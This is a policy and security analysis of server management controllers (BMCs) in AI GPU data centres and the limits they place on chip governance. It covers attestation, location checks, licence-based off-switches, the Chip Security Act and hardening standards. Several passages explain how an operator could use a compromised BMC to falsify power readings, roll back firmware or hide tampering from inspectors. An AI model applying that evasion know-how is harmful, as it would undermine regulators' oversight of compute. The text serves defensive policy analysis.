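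The results may not describe current machines exactly. The test server used VBIOS version 96.00.61, while NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes require at least 96.00.D9 for confidential computing on the H100. Gu and colleagues also found signs in NVIDIA's driver that Blackwell GPUs can start their internal manager through a different security processor. Someone would have to repeat the register scan on Blackwell to learn what its host can still read.

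### What a GPU's report doesn't cover

A valid report can make the rest of the server seem more secure than it is. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a verified result, including the GPU's model, the nonce, whether secure boot is on, and whether the driver and VBIOS versions match the reference files.

The name of NVIDIA's "driver" measurements is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer was surprised that verification still passed after they loaded an altered NVIDIA driver. A reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the GPU's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host.

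A tenant can check the driver through the host processor's attestation, which can measure the contents of the protected virtual machine. Intel's service combines processor and GPU attestation by checking the processor's report and sending the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common format for such combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The combined result covers the tenant's virtual machine and the GPU, but not software the operator runs outside them.

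A GPU doesn't measure the BMC, so its report would look the same whether or not the BMC was compromised. On the GB200 switch tray, the BMC has its own root of trust, and a verifier can request a separate report on the firmware stored in the BMC's flash chips. If an intruder used a flaw to run code in the BMC's working memory without changing the stored firmware, that report would probably still pass.

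The reference values cover the GPU's firmware and settings, but not the voltage supplied to the chip. If a BMC could lower that voltage enough to cause errors, as Chen and Oswald did with an Intel processor, the GPU's measurements would still match because its firmware would be unchanged. Nertney doesn't discuss voltage faults, and no published test shows whether an H100 would detect one.

The GPU's attestation measurements don't include the BMC's power and temperature readings. Attestation compares a hash with a value that NVIDIA published in advance, and NVIDIA can't publish a correct wattage for a GPU whose workload keeps changing. NVIDIA could have the GPU sign its power readings, which would stop the BMC from altering them undetected but wouldn't show that the GPU's own sensor was accurate.

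## What does a compromised management controller mean for chip governance?

A chip regulator wants assurances about an operator who already has the BMC's administrator password, so it is most concerned with different flaws than a company worried about intruders.

AMI's MegaRAC login flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0 because it lets an outsider create an administrator account. An operator already has the administrator password, so gains almost nothing from it. The flaws in Supermicro's firmware signature checks scored 7.2, partly because the attacker must already be an administrator, but they let an operator run altered firmware on the BMC, which the password alone doesn't allow. That firmware could falsify power readings, falsely report that an update was installed, or hold back an attestation request until the GPU is in an approved state.

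The order reverses for an outside intruder. Once in, the intruder can use the BMC's ordinary functions to switch off a thousand servers, or to start a host from another disk and copy the model stored on it. A signature flaw mainly helps the intruder stay hidden afterwards. The rankings below are inferred from what each kind of flaw allows.

| Flaw | Value to the operator | Value to an outside intruder |
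|---|---|---|
| Login bypass or leaked password | Almost none | High |
| Flaw in the BMC's signature check | High | Moderate |
| Path from BMC administrator to HMC administrator | Moderate | Moderate |
| Flaw in the GPU's own signature check (none publicly known on Hopper or Blackwell) | Very high | High |

Login flaws do matter if the governed party is a tenant. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to computing. The department reasoned that buyers could otherwise get round chip restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A customer who rents a whole machine normally has no BMC password. If the law relies on the cloud company to watch its customers, a customer could use a login flaw as a first step towards interfering with what the company sees.

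### Why an operator might not just open the case

An operator with physical access to a few servers may not need to compromise the BMC, because they can open each server and replace its flash chips, attach probes to the board or carry the GPUs across a border. This manual work has to be repeated on every server, so a compromised BMC becomes more useful as the number of servers grows.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers by what they can realistically do. Commercial companies mostly use logical attacks, such as modifying firmware where secure boot is weak or exploiting mistakes in the code that checks licences. Well-resourced groups can also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its emissions. States can cut open chips and edit their circuits with an ion beam, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. Exploiting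 a flaw in the BMC's signature check is a logical attack, so it is within reach of the commercial companies that a domestic regulator would mostly deal with.

The cost can be put as a simple comparison. Suppose altering a server by hand costs $1,000 in labour and lost computing time, while finding a way past the BMC's signature check costs $500,000 once and almost nothing per server after that. The two methods cost the same at

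500,000 ÷ 1,000 = 500 servers,

or 4,000 GPUs. These prices are invented, and on an unpatched Supermicro board the development cost would be far lower, since Binarly has published working sample files. The comparison also applies only to goals that both methods can reach, such as falsifying a server's power readings. Neither method gets unsigned firmware past the GPU's own checks.

The methods also leave different evidence. Opening 500 servers takes a team of people who might talk, breaks any seals an inspector has attached, and appears on the data centre's cameras. A BMC attack needs one or two people, and the operator controls the logs. An operator expecting an inspection could also restore the genuine firmware on each BMC in about 25 minutes, whereas a soldered component is harder to remove without a trace.

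This is a problem for the standard Ansari recommends, which is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than to make chips impossible to tamper with. Seals and inspections provide that evidence for physical attacks, but an operator who removes altered firmware may leave no trace of it. However, if an operator alters every BMC in the same way, an inspector has many chances to find one that is still altered, so an unannounced visit could expose the whole scheme.

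A government that openly breaks an agreement doesn't need to hide anything. It could use the BMC to work faster, but it could also open every server case by hand.

### Five mechanisms and a hostile BMC

A hostile BMC can interrupt every proposed mechanism, at the least by switching the server off. Whether this helps anyone evade governance depends on what the GPU does next. A mechanism "fails open" if the chip keeps running when the mechanism stops working, which benefits an operator who wants to escape control. It "fails closed" if the chip stops too, which benefits a saboteur.

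The table lists two versions of some mechanisms separately because the versions run on different computers. Most entries are inferences from each mechanism's design and from what a BMC can reach. They assume that the GPU's root of trust works and that its private key stays secret.

| Mechanism | Where its code runs | Can the BMC falsify it? | Can the BMC roll it back? | If the BMC blocks it, the chip |
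|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firmware identity** | GPU's root of trust | No | Possibly, but the report names the old version | Keeps running |
| **Location**, reply signed by the GPU | GPU and landmark servers | Only to look farther away | Possibly | Keeps running, unless a rule requires a location |
| **Location**, reported by an agent on the host | Host | Yes, by taking over the host | Yes, by the same route | Keeps running |
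| **Licence** checked by GPU firmware | GPU | No | Possibly, to a version with no licence check | Slows or stops when the licence runs out |
| **Off-switch** built into the silicon | Circuits across the GPU | No | No | Stops when the allowance runs out |
| **Usage**, from BMC readings | BMC | Yes | Yes | Keeps running |
| **Usage**, signed by the GPU | GPU | No | Possibly | Keeps running |
| **Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee** | Separate processor sealed in with the GPU | No | No, if the processor has a rollback counter | Stops after missing a required update |

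The word "possibly" appears often because it is unclear from NVIDIA's documents whether a GPU outside confidential computing mode rejects older signed firmware. If it does, blocking is all a BMC administrator can do to most of these mechanisms. If it doesn't, the administrator can remove any mechanism that exists only in firmware by installing a signed version from before NVIDIA added it.

Rollback does the least harm to firmware identity, because a regulator that sets a minimum firmware version would reject the GPU's report. But attestation by itself doesn't restrict anything, so the GPU would keep working until the regulator acted, for example by refusing the operator's next order of chips.

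### One millisecond, 150 kilometres

Suppose a landmark server sends a GPU a random number and the signed reply comes back 2 milliseconds later. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the GPU is at most 300 kilometres away. If a hostile BMC or host holds the reply for one more millisecond, the limit rises to

300,000 km/s × 0.003 s ÷ 2 = 450 km.

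Each added millisecond makes the GPU look up to 150 kilometres farther away. No delay can make it look nearer.

A compromised BMC can't make a GPU's reply travel faster than light, so a regulator can still use reply times to check where the GPU is. If the nearest restricted border is 1,500 kilometres from the landmark, a trusted server at a known location, the regulator can clear any GPU that replies within 10 milliseconds. A smuggled GPU 2,000 kilometres away can't reply in less than 13.3 milliseconds, whoever controls its BMC. Timing also exposes a relay attack, because forwarding the landmark's request to a GPU abroad adds time that the operator can't remove.

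The rule holds only if the regulator uses the speed of light as the limit. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, so some location systems convert delay into distance with a ratio measured on ordinary connections. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could make a chip appear closer to such a system by renting a private fibre line. If the regulator assumes 70 kilometres of distance for each millisecond of round trip, but the operator's fibre covers 100, a GPU 1,500 kilometres away replies in 15 milliseconds and appears to be 1,050 kilometres away.

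The GPU's signing time could cause a similar error. If the regulator subtracts 3 milliseconds for signing and the GPU needs only 1, the GPU will appear 300 kilometres nearer than it should. A cautious regulator would subtract nothing and accept a larger area of uncertainty. O'Gara and colleagues also describe attacks on the landmarks, such as flooding them with traffic or altering their clocks, and recommend using many landmarks and repeating the measurements.

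If a regulator suspects smuggling whenever it can't locate a GPU, an intruder could cast suspicion on a lawful company by delaying its GPUs' replies by 10 milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues list false alarms as an open problem because such alarms could disrupt chip users' work.

All these calculations assume that the GPU signs each reply itself. If an agent on the host measures the delay or reports the location, whoever controls the host can alter the result. An operator can do that directly, and an intruder in the BMC could do it by booting the host from a different disk.

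### NVIDIA's location software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, for checking where its GPUs are. It began as optional software that customers install themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes it as a way for data centres to monitor their GPUs, including their location. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that the tool also tracks power use, memory bandwidth and the condition of the links between GPUs, and that it has no kill switch.

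On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that NVIDIA presents it as a measure against smuggling and diversion. IANS reports that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau will use the results in audits. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and combines readings from servers with communication delays.

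Of those two kinds of evidence, the delay measured by a distant server is stronger if the GPU signs the reply, because the delay is then hard to shorten. Readings from the GPU's own server are only as reliable as the host and the BMC that supply them. Customer-installed software is likely to catch a reseller who ships GPUs abroad and stops reporting, because the missing GPUs would be obvious. It is less likely to catch an operator who keeps the software running and alters its data, and in either case the GPUs continue to work.

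The US Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The vote was 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

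The bill includes checks that don't depend on the chip. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of the chips, and timed signals to a landmark server, which could use software or firmware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes much the same choice in the later version. One option there is "company attestations", meaning a company's own statements rather than signed reports from a chip. A BMC can't interfere with an auditor who counts GPUs in a room, and a company can lie in a written statement without using a BMC.

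Industry disagrees with the bill's supporters about whether the timed signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment, Newsroom America reports. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is small next to the price of the chips, but it doesn't include protecting software on the host.

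The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the Senate would add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described three chip measures as candidates for inclusion. On 30 November, the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still arguing that the defence bill should contain such restrictions, according to IANS.

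Supporters stress that the bill requires no kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of it, quotes a clause saying that the bill cannot be used to require any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, including "geofencing", which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A chip would therefore keep working even if it failed a location check under this bill. That limits the damage an intruder could do, but it leaves enforcement to people who may learn of a diversion weeks later.

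### Licences and the power button

A firmware update could add a licence check to existing GPUs. A hostile BMC could not forge the regulator's signature on a licence, so the main danger is that it could roll the GPU back to firmware without the check.

An attacker might also interfere with the check itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common physical attack on secure boot, in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. Chen and Oswald changed a processor's voltage from a BMC without touching the board, so an attacker might be able to attack many GPUs this way remotely. But the disturbance must be timed precisely, and a management bus is slow. Nobody has publicly shown that a BMC can time it well enough or reach a data-centre GPU's voltage regulator.

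*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger version for future chips. Designers would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each GPU. Each block would control something the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. The blocks would work as follows.

1. When the GPU powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
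2. The block generates a random number, which the GPU's owner forwards to the regulator or another authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be barely enough once designers add defences against voltage faults and against attempts to read secrets from power use. Nobody has built a GPU with these blocks.

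Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted. A hostile BMC that carried the random numbers and licences could drop or delay them, but it couldn't forge or reuse a licence. The block has no firmware to roll back, because its rules are built into the circuits.

Switching the power off would not help an operator escape either, because the allowance returns to zero. If a meter instead counted up from zero to a limit, and kept the count in memory that is erased when the power goes off, an operator could reset the count by having the BMC restart the server just before the limit. The operator could automate this for every GPU in the building.

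Petrie's choice also helps against smuggling. A smuggler has to unplug a GPU to move it, which erases any remaining allowance. The GPU then can't do any work until the authoriser signs a new licence.

Changes to the chip itself would be slow to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected hardware in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Until then, regulators would have to rely on firmware and on the assumption that operators can't roll it back.

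### Usage reports and a legal threshold

Usage reports are the mechanism most exposed to a compromised BMC, because a BMC already collects much of the data. Petrie and Aarne, whose project has built a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, describe power use as "difficult to falsify without physical modifications". That is true of a measurement from a probe clamped to a cable, but not of a reading that passes through the BMC, because altered firmware can change the reading without anyone opening the case.

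A modest error could matter legally. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and this brings extra duties. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations and a regulator estimates the total from the GPUs' energy use. In the earlier example of an eight-GPU server, a BMC could attribute about 30 percent of the GPUs' power to other parts without changing the server's total. The estimate would then come to

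1.4 × 10²⁵ × (3,900 ÷ 5,600) ≈ 0.98 × 10²⁵,

which is just under the threshold. A real estimate would have its own errors, since the number of operations per watt varies, and a careful regulator would investigate any total so close to the line.

If the GPU signed its own reports, the BMC could not change them. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and data sent between chips. Ansari regards adapting them as the cheapest approach but trusts it least against a determined attacker, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them. The H100 also turns off its performance counters in confidential computing mode. A regulator that wanted both protected data and counts of operations would probably need NVIDIA to give the GPU a way to sign its totals without exposing the counters to anyone else.

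A signed count can still mislead a regulator who doesn't know how many GPUs took part. The operator could leave some GPUs out of the report, or split one training run between data centres that report separately. Tampering with the BMC would do little to help the operator with this, and accurate BMC readings might even help expose unreported GPUs, because they still draw power.

### The BMC as a guarantee processor

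Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees go furthest in excluding the BMC. Petrie and colleagues would seal in an extra processor with the GPU, called a guarantee processor, which would sign its own reports. The BMC would control only the power supply and perhaps the delivery of updates.

On today's servers, a BMC that discards a security fix and reports success leaves a vulnerable GPU running indefinitely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor should block the GPU unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Under that rule, an operator who discarded updates would lose the use of the GPU within three months.

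This design needs new hardware, so Petrie and Aarne also consider existing parts that could do the job sooner, including the BMC. Some servers carry the BMC on a removable card that follows an industry standard called DC-SCM, and NVIDIA's NVL72 racks use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. A manufacturer could replace this card with one built for governance without redesigning the motherboard. The card already receives power readings, and it might be able to read the GPU's memory directly.

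The same features are weaknesses if the operator is the adversary. A card that is easy to install is also easy to remove, so it would need its own seal or enclosure. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the card isn't on the main path for the GPU's data, which makes its readings easier to fake. Confidential computing mode currently blocks other devices from reading GPU memory, so they expect NVIDIA might have to change that too. They consider the network card a stronger candidate because data going to other servers has to pass through it.

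Few writers on governance discuss the BMC. Petrie and Aarne do, but mainly as a place to put a safeguard. O'Gara and colleagues don't mention it in their analysis of attacks on location checks and licences. It is also absent from Ansari's descriptions of 20 governance mechanisms and three grades of attacker, and from Petrie's lists of attacks on the off-switch. Gu and colleagues do include the BMC among an attacker's tools, but their subject is the security of tenants' data.

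The omission matters little for Petrie's off-switch, whose design treats the BMC as untrusted without naming it. It matters more for mechanisms that use existing servers. Ansari reasons that signed firmware and secure boot, which the H100 has, can in principle defend against commercial attackers. But the BMC beside an H100 may have much weaker checks, as Binarly found on Supermicro's boards, and a regulator who relied on the BMC's readings would be exposed to those weaknesses.

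### When an intruder controls the off-switch

A mechanism that stops unlicensed GPUs can also stop licensed ones. Regulators considering remote control would have to weigh that risk as well as the price of the hardware.

An intruder with administrator access to a data centre's BMCs can already switch off every server, and no chip-level guarantee prevents this. The operator can usually recover by regaining control of the BMCs and turning the machines back on. If the GPUs had Petrie's off-switch, they would restart with no allowance, so recovery would also depend on the authoriser.

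Petrie's calculations assume 1,000 security blocks per GPU and two licences per block each day. For 100,000 GPUs, that is 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second. If an intruder restarted all the GPUs at once, the GPUs would need 100 million licences before they could work normally. An authoriser with no spare capacity would take 12 hours to issue them, and the intruder could then restart the GPUs again. This scenario is an extrapolation from Petrie's design, and issuing one licence for many blocks might reduce the load.

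Attackers could also target the authoriser. Petrie points out that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, while stealing the keys would let an attacker issue unlimited licences. Petrie's defences include backups in several places, a different key for each batch of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign. Some of these defences conflict, since each extra backup is another place from which the keys could be stolen.

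Longer licences would let data centres keep working while the authoriser is unreachable, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days. But they would also let an operator who has broken the rules keep working for longer. With 14-day licences, a regulator who discovered a forbidden training run on the first day might have to wait two weeks for the GPUs to stop. A BMC could stop them in seconds, but only if the operator cooperated.

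Petrie and colleagues describe an enclosure that can destroy a GPU's secrets, and optionally the GPU itself, if someone tries to open it. They keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An intruder might still cause a long outage, but couldn't use the enclosure to destroy a country's GPUs.

Foreign buyers also worry that a rival government may control the licences. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and a political rather than a technical one. China raised it in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals for location tracking and claims that remote-shutdown technology was ready, but published no technical evidence. The campaign page for *The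 Chip Security Act* quotes NVIDIA's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

No public evidence contradicts NVIDIA, but a buyer can't fully check the claim. Gu and colleagues found more than a thousand readable registers on the H100 whose purpose is mostly undocumented, and the H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation. A buyer who fears a remote shutdown also has to consider the BMC, which is designed to allow one and often runs firmware from another foreign company.

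## How can the management controller be constrained or checked?

A buyer who fears a remote shutdown and a regulator who fears false power readings both need some limit on what a BMC can do. There are three main ways to get one: the owner can harden the BMC against intruders, another chip can check the BMC's firmware, or engineers can design the server so that no guarantee depends on the BMC.

### Hardening the BMC

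*Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, a guide the NSA and CISA published in June 2023, advises server owners to replace default passwords, give each administrator a separate account, and check for new firmware monthly or quarterly. It also recommends putting BMCs on their own VLAN, a virtual network that switches keep apart from other traffic on the same cables. The advice covers unused BMCs too, because someone might connect one by accident. The agencies warn that antivirus software and intrusion detection don't work against a compromised BMC. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes much of the guide's advice.

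Moore ended the 2026 survey with six measures in order of priority. The table combines two of them because both amount to switching IPMI off. The last column lists drawbacks inferred from how administrators use each function.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Switch IPMI off and use only Redfish | Ends the password leak and removes most of the attack surface | Older management tools stop working |
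| Close the channel from the host to the BMC | Stops programs on the host from reconfiguring the BMC without a login | No in-band updates, and no way to reset a lost BMC password from the host |
| Use a different user name and password on every device | One stolen password opens only one BMC | A password database to maintain and protect |
| Give each BMC its own VLAN | An intruder in one BMC can't easily reach the next | Much more network configuration |
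| Use a dedicated management port | Keeps the BMC off the server's ordinary network | A second cable and switch port for each server |

The 2023 guide recommends separating BMCs from other machines. Moore also wants to separate them from one another, since any device on the same network can exploit some flaws without logging in. This is hard at scale because the VLAN standard allows only 4,094 networks, and a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 BMCs. Moore recommends the measure only where the network's layout allows it.

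Prompt patching doesn't replace the other measures. Of the 694 HPE controllers Moore found with factory passwords, 269 were running the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4. Owners also depend on firmware makers for some protections, such as loading programs at random memory addresses and replacing old signing keys.

Cloudflare is an example of a careful operator. According to Chamorro and Weekly, its management networks are reachable only from inside each data centre, and administrators must first log in to an intermediate machine. It changes the passwords on default accounts and also disables the accounts. It leaves the channel from the host open so that in-band updates still work, but restricts which programs can use it. For the DGX H100, NVIDIA's *Security* recommends a dedicated management network with a firewall. These measures can be neglected if no one is responsible for them, and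 InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* warns that often neither the infrastructure team nor the security team takes responsibility for BMC security.

These measures do not constrain an operator who wants to evade governance, because the operator can reverse most of the settings as soon as an inspector leaves. Patches are a partial exception, because a patch that repairs the signature check would stop even an administrator from installing altered BMC firmware. But the operator decides whether to install the patch. A regulator could require a minimum firmware version, but would need evidence of the installed version from something other than the BMC.

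### Protect, detect and recover

A separate root of trust can provide that evidence. The main US guidance on the subject is NIST Special Publication 800-193, which NIST (2018) released in final form in May 2018. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft, applies it to BMCs, GPUs, power supplies and even fans that have their own firmware. The draft describes three functions:

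- **Protect.** A device accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and an attacker has no way around the check.
- **Detect.** Before the firmware runs, a component that the firmware can't alter checks it for changes.
- **Recover.** If the firmware is damaged, the device restores a good copy from protected storage or over the network.

Designs vary, but a board with a separate security chip typically works like this:

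1. When mains power arrives, the security chip starts first and holds the BMC in reset.
2. It reads the BMC's flash memory and checks the maker's signature on the firmware.
3. If the signature is valid, it lets the BMC start. It may then block writes to the protected parts of the flash.
4. If the signature is invalid, it copies in a backup, checks that, and tries again.
5. It records what happened so that an administrator can investigate.

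Russinovich writes in a 2022 post, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, that Microsoft's Azure cloud uses a design called Cerberus to enforce the integrity of BMC firmware and stop malware from persisting there. Such a check should catch an implant like iLOBleed, because the security chip reads the flash directly.

A start-up check doesn't catch code that exists only in the BMC's working memory, and a BMC can go for months without a restart. Owners can reduce this risk by restarting their BMCs on a schedule, which interrupts remote management for a few minutes each time.

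Settings are harder to check than firmware because the owner has to be able to change them. Regenscheid wants devices to confirm that new settings are well formed and that an administrator has authorised them, but acknowledges that a well-formed setting can still be harmful. Moore found, for example, that some BMCs accepted an unsigned archive of saved settings, which could add a file that the BMC ran with full privileges at every start. The file survived a reset, and a signature check on the firmware would have passed because the firmware was unchanged.

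Restoring the BMC's firmware from a backup leaves the BMC open to the same attack if the backup has the flaw that the attacker used. Restoring the firmware can also destroy evidence, so Regenscheid recommends saving the altered copy where practical. If the security chip finds no good copy of the firmware, the BMC may not start, and someone then has to visit the server.

### What the standard leaves to the owner

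Regenscheid distinguishes authentic updates from authorised ones. The maker's signature shows that an update is authentic, while the system's owner normally has the authority to install it. Giving the owner this authority is sensible for ordinary security, but it makes the standard less useful for governance.

The draft requires devices to be able to block unauthorised rollback to a version with a known weakness, so an owner could still authorise a rollback on a server that meets the requirement. The draft also lets a device offer a local update method that skips the signature check if someone is physically at the machine. Using a remote console doesn't count as physical presence, so the exception is of little use to a distant intruder. But Regenscheid warns that it leaves devices open to "rogue administrators", which would include an operator evading chip governance.

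A regulator would have to ask for more than compliance with SP 800-193. It might require the BMC to have no local exception, and allow only the maker or the regulator to authorise a rollback. Both rules would make repairs harder. If a faulty release affected 1,250 eight-GPU servers and an authorised technician had to spend 15 minutes at each one, the work would take about 312 hours, or nearly eight weeks for one full-time technician.

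Signing keys involve a similar choice. If a device's list of trusted keys can change, the maker can replace a stolen key, but an attacker may be able to tamper with the list. A permanent list avoids tampering, but the maker can't remove a stolen key from it.

### Caliptra and the wires on the board

An operator could also get past a separate security chip by putting an implant like Hudson's on the wires to the flash memory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* states that a physical attacker with reasonable skill can defeat a separate root of trust this way.

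Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside the chip it protects, where those wires are much harder to reach. It is meant for processors, GPUs and other accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware.

Caliptra is one of the first parts of the chip to start. The rest of the chip sends it a hash of each piece of firmware, along with the security settings. Caliptra stores these measurements and signs them with a key unique to that chip. The core design only handles measurement and identity, while a larger version, the Subsystem, also handles updates and recovery. The designers judged that leaving recovery out of the core did not reduce security, because a physical attacker can defeat recovery wherever it is located.

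An operator may therefore be able to stop a BMC from repairing itself but should find it much harder to produce a false report about it. The measured settings include whether debug access is on, so the operator couldn't turn it on unnoticed. The design also accounts for attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or clock, but not for those who open the chip's package. One weakness is that Caliptra relies on the rest of the chip to send accurate measurements. The specification lists false measurements as a threat, with no countermeasure beside it. Outside reviewers have audited the hardware design and firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), but an audit of the shared design doesn't cover how each manufacturer connects it to the rest of a chip.

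A server can use both approaches. Lattice's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* shows a separate root-of-trust chip on the board working with several Caliptra devices. The separate chip handles protection and recovery, and each Caliptra device reports on the chip it is part of.

### What AI servers have in 2026

There appears to be no public count of AI servers by type of root of trust, though manufacturers' documents and trade reports give partial information.

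| Technology | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate root of trust for the BMC | In use on NVIDIA's Grace systems and GB200 switch trays |
| Root of trust inside the BMC chip | Available on the AST2600, but Supermicro left it off or incomplete on some boards |
| Caliptra inside the BMC chip | Planned for ASPEED's AST2700 |
| Caliptra inside the GPU | NVIDIA backs the project, but Hopper and Blackwell use its own FSP |
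| BMC and root of trust combined in one new chip | Demonstrated on GB200 servers in October 2025 |

SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* says that Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell fit a separate root-of-trust chip to their servers, though this refers to servers in general rather than AI servers specifically. On the DGX H100, a feature called Secure Flash blocks unsigned firmware, but NVIDIA doesn't say which component enforces it.

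The open designs are still changing. Engineers were working on Caliptra 2.2 in August 2026, when CHIPS Alliance (2026) published a programme of talks covering new ways to deliver firmware to it over USB. OpenPRoT, a project to specify an open root of trust for the whole board, was less developed. In June, its *Firmware Resiliency* page had only "TBD" under the headings for the board and its connected devices.

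### Is OpenBMC safer?

Anyone can read OpenBMC's source code, and an owner can fix a flaw without waiting for a vendor. Cloudflare chose OpenBMC for these reasons. Chamorro and Weekly expected it to provide a current Linux kernel, finer control over accounts and faster patches.

However, making code public doesn't guarantee that someone will find its flaws. In 2021, Google researchers found a login bypass in OpenBMC's IPMI software with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Moore's project found more critical flaws there five years later. Such flaws can affect every brand that uses OpenBMC's code, but any shared code carries this risk, including closed code such as AMI's MegaRAC.

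OpenBMC's more distinctive advantage for governance is that an inspector could compile the published code and compare the result with what a server is running. This would require the same source to produce an identical file every time it is compiled, and a root of trust to measure the installed copy.

Phadke of Microsoft and Costa of KonaSense, a security company, have proposed a finer version of this check, which CHIPS Alliance lists in its 2026 programme. BMC firmware normally has one signature for the whole file. They would record each software package in a public log that nobody can rewrite, then combine the packages' hashes in pairs until only one hash remains, which the BMC's boot signature would cover. To prove that one of *n* packages is included, the BMC needs to supply only about log₂ *n* other hashes, or ten for a file with 1,024 packages. An inspector could then confirm that a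 BMC has the fixed version of its IPMI software without examining the other packages.

Who holds the signing key matters more to a regulator than whether the code is open. An operator that builds and signs its own OpenBMC firmware can patch a flaw in a day and can as easily add a program that falsifies power readings. The root of trust would accept either version. A regulator could allow operators to build their own firmware if it approved each version's hash and checked it through attestation, but urgent patches would then have to wait for approval.

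### Designing around the BMC

Regenscheid notes that a device passing updates to others doesn't need to be trusted if each recipient checks the update it receives. NVIDIA's GPUs already apply this principle to the BMC by checking firmware signatures. Designers could extend these checks to other requests from the BMC, though each protection would remove a tool used by the people who repair the machine.

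| Request from the BMC | Protection | Cost to repair and operation |
|---|---|---|
| Set an unsafe voltage | A fixed limit in the voltage regulator, and a sensor in the GPU that stops it if the supply is wrong | Engineers can't use unusual voltages to diagnose a failing board, and false alarms stop jobs |
| Install old firmware | A counter in the GPU that only goes up | The operator can't undo a bad release and must wait for the maker to issue a corrected one |
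| Open a debug connection | The GPU requires the maker's signed permission and erases its secrets first | Some faulty GPUs have to go back to the maker |
| Report power use | An auditor's meter outside the server | The auditor needs access to the building, and repairs near the meter need supervision |

Chen and Oswald recommended the voltage protections, and Caliptra's designers plan for both rollback and debug attacks. No GPU server is publicly known to have all four protections, and none of them would stop the BMC from switching the server off.

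This approach constrains an unwilling operator better than the others, because the protections don't depend on the operator's settings or the BMC's firmware. It will also take the longest to deploy, since most of it requires new chips or boards. Hardening can begin now on existing servers and would protect them from outside intruders in the meantime.

### Could the BMC enforce the rules?

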